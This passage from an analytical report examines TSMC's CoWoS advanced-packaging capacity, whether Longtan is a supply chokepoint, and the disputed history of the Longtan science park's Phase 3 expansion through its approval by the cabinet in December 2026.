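AI accelerators need this kind of packaging, but companies other than TSMC could supply it. Intel offers a rival method, EMIB-T, which puts small silicon bridges inside the substrate, and AsiaAI.FYI named Google and Amazon as possible customers for it. In July, Wei welcomed more suppliers of advanced packaging because they give customers more flexibility, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社, 2026). 黃 is more sceptical, arguing that Intel's capacity is limited, that Samsung has less production experience, and that testing a design with a new supplier and moving it into volume production takes at least two to three years. Customers therefore have alternatives to TSMC, but these would be of little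 use in a sudden shortage.

Packaging is also concentrated in Taiwan. All 11 of the TSMC facilities on the Tom's Hardware list are there, as are several of the outside packagers. ASE, SPIL, Powertech and KYEC were receiving work that TSMC could not handle, according to 中央社's *台積電CoWoS供不應求 封測台廠、英特爾受惠訂單外溢* (2026). The investors cited in June expected such firms to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, bringing the industry's total close to 200,000. Some of that added output may involve only the on-substrate step, done on interposers from TSMC.

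TSMC's planned packaging plants in Arizona will not change this soon. In December 2025, TrendForce reported, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC would convert part of its Arizona campus to packaging because it could not wait for a new site. By July 2026, according to Wallstreetcn, TSMC planned two packaging plants in the state and had applied for a construction permit for the first. It had also signed a ten-year agreement to use packaging and testing services from Amkor, an American packager. Wallstreetcn gave no opening dates, but TSMC began building AP6 in 2020 and opened it in June 2023, so a new plant still waiting for its permit in mid-2026 might open around 2029. A converted building could be ready sooner.

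However, the concentration of packaging in Taiwan makes the island a chokepoint, not Longtan. It even weakens the case that Longtan is one, because TSMC has other packaging plants nearby, at Hsinchu and Zhunan, which use the company's engineers and suppliers. Those plants would help less if an earthquake or power failure affected all of northern Taiwan. In that case, the plants in Taichung, Chiayi and Tainan would be a better reserve because they are further away.

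The claim that Longtan does a large part of the work is the weakest of the four. Even the top of the range above is about a sixth of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, and AP8 alone should have about twice that amount. If outside packagers are included, 20,000 wafers a month would be 10 to 12 percent of the industry's total.

Replacing that capacity would take time. Equipment makers need at least seven to nine months to deliver machines, according to Chen's July report. A whole plant takes longer, even in an existing building. TSMC agreed to buy AP8 in August 2024, and the Commercial Times expected only small-scale production there by the end of 2025. TSMC is trying to shorten part of this process. Jun He described a test line at a new park in Kaohsiung where suppliers could try out equipment for CoWoS. The aim is to approve new tools and materials within a year.

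However, TSMC is already adding capacity fast. Chen and Chen expected it to be able to process 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. To reach 130,000 a year later, it would have to add about 5,000 every month, so 20,000 is roughly four months of growth. TSMC could not simply use the new lines as spares, because customers have already ordered those lines' output. Wallstreetcn reported that orders extended into 2027.

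The investors put the gap between CoWoS supply and demand at about 20 percent in June 2026 and expected it to fall to about 10 percent by the end of the year. If Longtan then lost 20,000 wafers a month of CoWoS, the gap would return to about 20 percent, which would be serious for customers waiting for accelerators but no worse than in June. The effect would be smaller if Longtan's share is below 10 percent of TSMC's total.

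If AP3 stopped, Apple would probably suffer more than the AI companies, at least until Chiayi can make WMCM packages in large numbers. Supply-chain sources told Chen in September that Nvidia and Apple dominate TSMC's packaging resources, and AP6 can switch capacity between InFO and CoWoS. TSMC might therefore have to decide how much of AP6 to give to phone processors, and any CoWoS capacity it switched to them would reduce the supply for AI.

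## The expansion plan: dropped in 2023, approved in 2026

Tenants have leased all the land at Longtan, so a large new plant would have to go on the land that the Phase 3 expansion would add on the park's east side. The government originally planned this expansion for a TSMC wafer plant, which would be the company's first front-end plant in the park.

### The plan of 2022

On 3 November 2022, shortly before local elections, Premier Su Tseng-chang visited the park and announced the expansion, according to 愛傳媒's *讓園停滯3年* (2026). Su told ministries to study whether it was feasible. In December the Bureau said that TSMC would use the land to make 1.4-nanometre chips, more advanced than any it then produced. (Such figures are now names for generations of chips, not measurements.)

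The plan covered 158.59 hectares, about one and a half times the size of the existing park. Most of it was farmland, and about 88 percent was privately owned. The state could buy land from owners who agreed to sell and expropriate the rest, with compensation. In June 2023 the Bureau published an outline of the project, and the Taipei Times reported that TSMC might start building as early as 2026.

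According to a Taipei Times editorial, officials had discussed the project for three years before making it public, and most residents did not know it would take their homes or fields. At the first hearing, in July 2023, the Bureau promised fair compensation and forecast 5,900 jobs.

Some objections had little to do with money. *Ancestral temples fight for their roots* (2023), a Reuters report in The Star, describes two families with ancestral temples in the area. Chen Ting-yen, whose household lived next to its temple and graves, said that "roots cannot be moved". Other residents feared that compensation would not buy a new home. Hsu Shih-jung, a professor of land economics, told the hearing that the rich could plunder land while ordinary people faced eviction.

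In September the Bureau reduced the area by a fifth, which cut the number of affected households from 162 to 77. The protests continued, including one outside the presidential office.

### TSMC withdraws

TSMC pulled out on 17 October 2023, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Decides Not to Enter Longtan Park, Continues Land Assessment* (2023). A residents' group had already written on Facebook that the company was leaving because talks had broken down the previous Friday. TSMC then said that it was no longer considering a site in Phase 3 "under present conditions" (Wang, *TSMC ditches Longtan chip fab site*), wording that left it free to return later. The company added that it was only a tenant and that the government was responsible for planning science parks.

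TSMC could build elsewhere. The economy ministry said that science parks in central and southern Taiwan had 426 hectares for new chip factories, and the company expanded in Tainan, Kaohsiung and Chiayi.

The residents' group asked the Bureau to scrap the plan, but the Bureau said it would go ahead for other companies. In February 2024, Chuang and Ke wrote in *Longtan Science Park Phase 3 development project set to boost compound semiconductor* that the project was an opportunity for makers of compound semiconductors, which are chips made from materials such as gallium nitride instead of plain silicon.

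### The plan that the cabinet approved

The Bureau later reduced the area to 89.63 hectares. Its September 2023 cut would have left about 127 hectares, so this was probably a further reduction. It then held two public hearings, in late 2025 and early 2026, and enlarged the area to 104.19 hectares. About 46 hectares of this was for factories, according to 台灣產經新聞網. The final plan covers 104.65 hectares.

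The plan went through these stages in 2026:

1. In May, the National Science and Technology Council's review committee for science parks passed it.
2. In June, the council sent it to the cabinet.
3. On 17 September, the National Development Council, the cabinet's planning body, approved it.
4. On 2 December, the cabinet gave its own approval.

The Bureau announced the decision the next day. It said that several chipmakers wanted to be near Hsinchu, where skilled workers and suppliers are concentrated, and that neither Hsinchu nor Longtan had land left to rent. It aims to make the new land available in stages from the end of 2028, according to 中央社's *台積電有望重返龍潭？* (2026).

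Development will cost about NT$95.6 billion, according to *龍科三期土地擴建拍板 是否進駐台積回應了* (廖, 2026). The Bureau forecasts a yearly turnover of NT$550 billion once the project is complete. If the 0.2 percent management fee still applies, it would bring in NT$1.1 billion a year, just over 1 percent of the development cost, so rent would have to cover most of that cost.

The forecasts for the site have changed a good deal:

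| Date of forecast | Area (hectares) | Yearly turnover (NT$ billion) | Jobs | Turnover per job (NT$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 158.59 | 600–650 | 5,900 | 102–110 |
| August 2026 | 104.19 | 310 | about 6,200 | 50 |
| September 2026 | 104.65 | 550 | 4,500 | 122 |

Between August and September 2026 the expansion's area hardly changed, but forecast turnover rose by 77 percent and forecast jobs fell by 27 percent. Officials announced the new figures without explaining the difference. A likely reason is that the August forecast assumed a mixture of industries. In June the city was still listing net-zero technology and aerospace alongside semiconductors (謝, 2026, *年產值上看3100億！龍科三期加速推動 桃園打造半導體廊帶*). The September forecast has a turnover per job close to that of the 2023 plan, which was for a TSMC wafer plant.

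Neither forecast is a safe guide to what the site will earn. The park's first display factories fell far short of theirs.

### Has TSMC agreed to come?

The cabinet approved land for high-tech companies, not a TSMC factory. The Bureau confirmed in writing in May 2026 that TSMC has applied to build there, but the company has not publicly committed to doing so.

According to 廖, the Bureau also said that the company would decide what to do at the site. AI News NQ Analysis' *Hsinchu Science Park* (2026), a machine summary of a news agency report, describes a weaker commitment, in which TSMC had expressed interest in a plant if the necessary procedures went through. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can apply for a site before deciding to build on it. Wu's *Longtan Phase 3 to be Submitted to National Science and Technology Council* (2026) reports that Taoyuan's mayor, Chang San-cheng,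 declined to name the company in May but said that everyone could guess.

TSMC has been careful in its own statements. In May it said it did not rule out any possibility. On 4 December, two days after the cabinet's approval, it told 廖 that many factors affected its choice of sites and that it was still working with the authorities to assess suitable land in Taiwan. TSMC said almost the same about assessing land when it withdrew in 2023, so the statement is weak evidence either way.

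The detailed factory plans come from unnamed people in the supply chain. In August 台灣產經新聞網 relayed two versions:

- the site could hold two or three 1.4-nanometre wafer plants and two packaging plants, for a maximum of five;
- the firmer plan was for two 1.4-nanometre wafer plants and one plant for packaging on panels.

HotHardware reported the smaller version as settled. Unnamed sources also told the United Daily News that TSMC might invest NT$500 billion to NT$600 billion, according to Focus Taiwan. TSMC has confirmed neither the plants nor the amount.

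Market observers expect the packaging plants to use CoPoS, and the plants would matter most for the supply of AI accelerators if they did. This is plausible because TSMC's trial line for that method is already in Longtan. According to 謝, the deputy head of the city's economic development department said in June that Phase 3 and nearby industrial land would form an advanced packaging corridor. However, the corridor covers a much wider area, and the statement could refer to other companies.

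Longtan is also unlikely to be where TSMC first makes 1.4-nanometre chips. HotHardware expected trial production in late 2027 or 2028, before the Bureau is due to have the land.

### Compensation and local opinion

In 2023 the government was offering owners the market value of their land. By June 2026 the city had set out more generous terms, according to 謝:

- two appraisers would value each property, and the state would use the higher price in negotiating a purchase;
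- farmers who lost their land would have help in keeping their farmers' insurance;
- owners of legal farmhouses would be able to rebuild them;
- the city would provide support for moving factories and graves.

The city was also seeking temporary social housing and rent subsidies, according to *龍科三期拚9月核定 桃市府助攻台積電等大廠來落腳* (楊, 2026). It planned to build a replacement for Delong elementary school before moving the pupils. In October it signed an agreement to buy land for another school, which it hopes to open in the 2030 school year.

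These measures could help residents who feared they could not afford another home, but they do much less for families who do not want to move their temples or graves at any price. The city also said only that it would seek some of the help, so owners could not yet count on receiving it.

Some evidence suggests that opinion has shifted. The United Daily News reported in May that many affected residents had warmed to a TSMC plant. An unnamed source familiar with the area told 台灣產經新聞網 that residents had seen TSMC bring jobs and transport projects to southern Taiwan, and that some now felt that, without the company, their land was good only for growing tea. HotHardware wrote that residents had petitioned the authorities to reconsider the boundary. The Bureau enlarged the site after the hearings, which fits that account, but it may have had other reasons.

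None of these reports gives the number of owners for and against. A 2025 city survey of landowners at another site in Longtan is a reason for caution. It asked about redeveloping 11.81 hectares of farmland, and about half the owners replied, with similar numbers in favour and against, according to 葉 (2026), in *桃市府再推龍潭大昌路西側區段徵收意願調查*. The city sent out a new survey in September 2026, hoping that news of Phase 3 would win more support. The 2025 result concerns different land and predates the news of TSMC's return, so it cannot settle whether Phase 3 owners are in favour. The number who agree to sell before the state resorts to expropriation will be a better test.

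### The dispute over the delay

The delay became an issue in the November 2026 election for mayor of Taoyuan. On 22 November Premier Cho Jung-tai spoke at a rally for Huang Shih-chieh, who was running against Chang. Cho said that the cabinet had approved Phase 3 in November 2022, but that the city had failed to solve the land problem, lost TSMC and made no progress for three years. He considered obtaining land for major projects an important part of a local government's work.

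Chang replied the next day that Cho had the facts wrong. Chang said the National Development Council had passed the current plan only in September and that the papers had been on Cho's desk for two months. Niu Hsu-ting, a legislator campaigning with Chang, produced a 2023 letter from the cabinet's secretary-general. According to 愛傳媒, the letter stated that the cabinet had received only a preliminary feasibility report and that land acquisition and other procedures would take years.

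The dates mostly support Chang on approval. In November 2022 Su announced the project and ordered a feasibility study, which is different from approving a finished plan. The Bureau's statement in June 2023 that the cabinet had approved the expansion gives Cho some support, but the letter suggests this approval was permission to continue planning.

Responsibility for the delay is harder to assign. Su announced the project before Chang took office in December 2022. The Bureau, a central government body, leads the project with the city's assistance, and it drew the original boundary and ran the hearing that angered residents. The city therefore did not create the land dispute, though it might have done more to resolve it.

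The city also kept working on the expansion after TSMC withdrew. In June 2024 it began revising its land-use zones, partly to make room for the Longtan expansion, and in January 2025 it sent the result to the interior ministry (Taoyuan City Government, 2026, *桃園市國土功能分區圖（草案）*). The city counted 93 formal meetings on the expansion between Chang's arrival and September 2026 (黃駿騏, 2026, *桃市府提「三大配套」助攻*). That count shows the city was active, but it is little help in judging whether the city could have moved faster.

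Chang's complaint about the papers was accurate, but it concerned a much shorter delay. The cabinet approved the plan 76 days after the council's decision and four days after the election on 28 November. That timing fits Chang's suspicion that Cho was holding the papers back for political reasons, but ordinary review could also have taken that long.

### What has to happen before a plant can open

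The Bureau is working on several steps at the same time to save time:

- Environmental review. The project needs a second-stage assessment, a fuller study than the initial review. Objections could lengthen it or lead to changes in the plan.
- Land use. The Bureau needs a development permit to turn the land, most of it farmland, into an industrial site.
- Land. The Bureau and the city must buy the private plots or expropriate them, and help residents to move. The city aims to finish by October 2028. As recently as August, the government's target was the end of 2029, with public works to begin in 2030.
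- Water. A plant in northern Taoyuan should supply 40,000 tonnes of recycled water a day from July 2031, rising to 72,000 tonnes in December 2035 at the earliest, according to 黃駿騏 (2026), in *龍科三期開發邁進新階段*. Chang said in May that companies wanted to use as much recycled water as possible, ideally nothing else.
- Power. Taipower, the state electricity company, plans to spend about NT$12.1 billion on power lines and substations.

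Officials have set a target date for the land but not for the first factory. If TSMC received land at the end of 2028 and built as fast as it did at Zhunan, where AP6 took about three years, a plant could open in the second half of 2031, soon after the recycled water is due to arrive. If the land came at the end of 2029, as the government was planning in August, the plant could open in late 2032 or 2033. A wafer plant could take longer to reach full production, because TSMC would have to install and test its equipment in stages.
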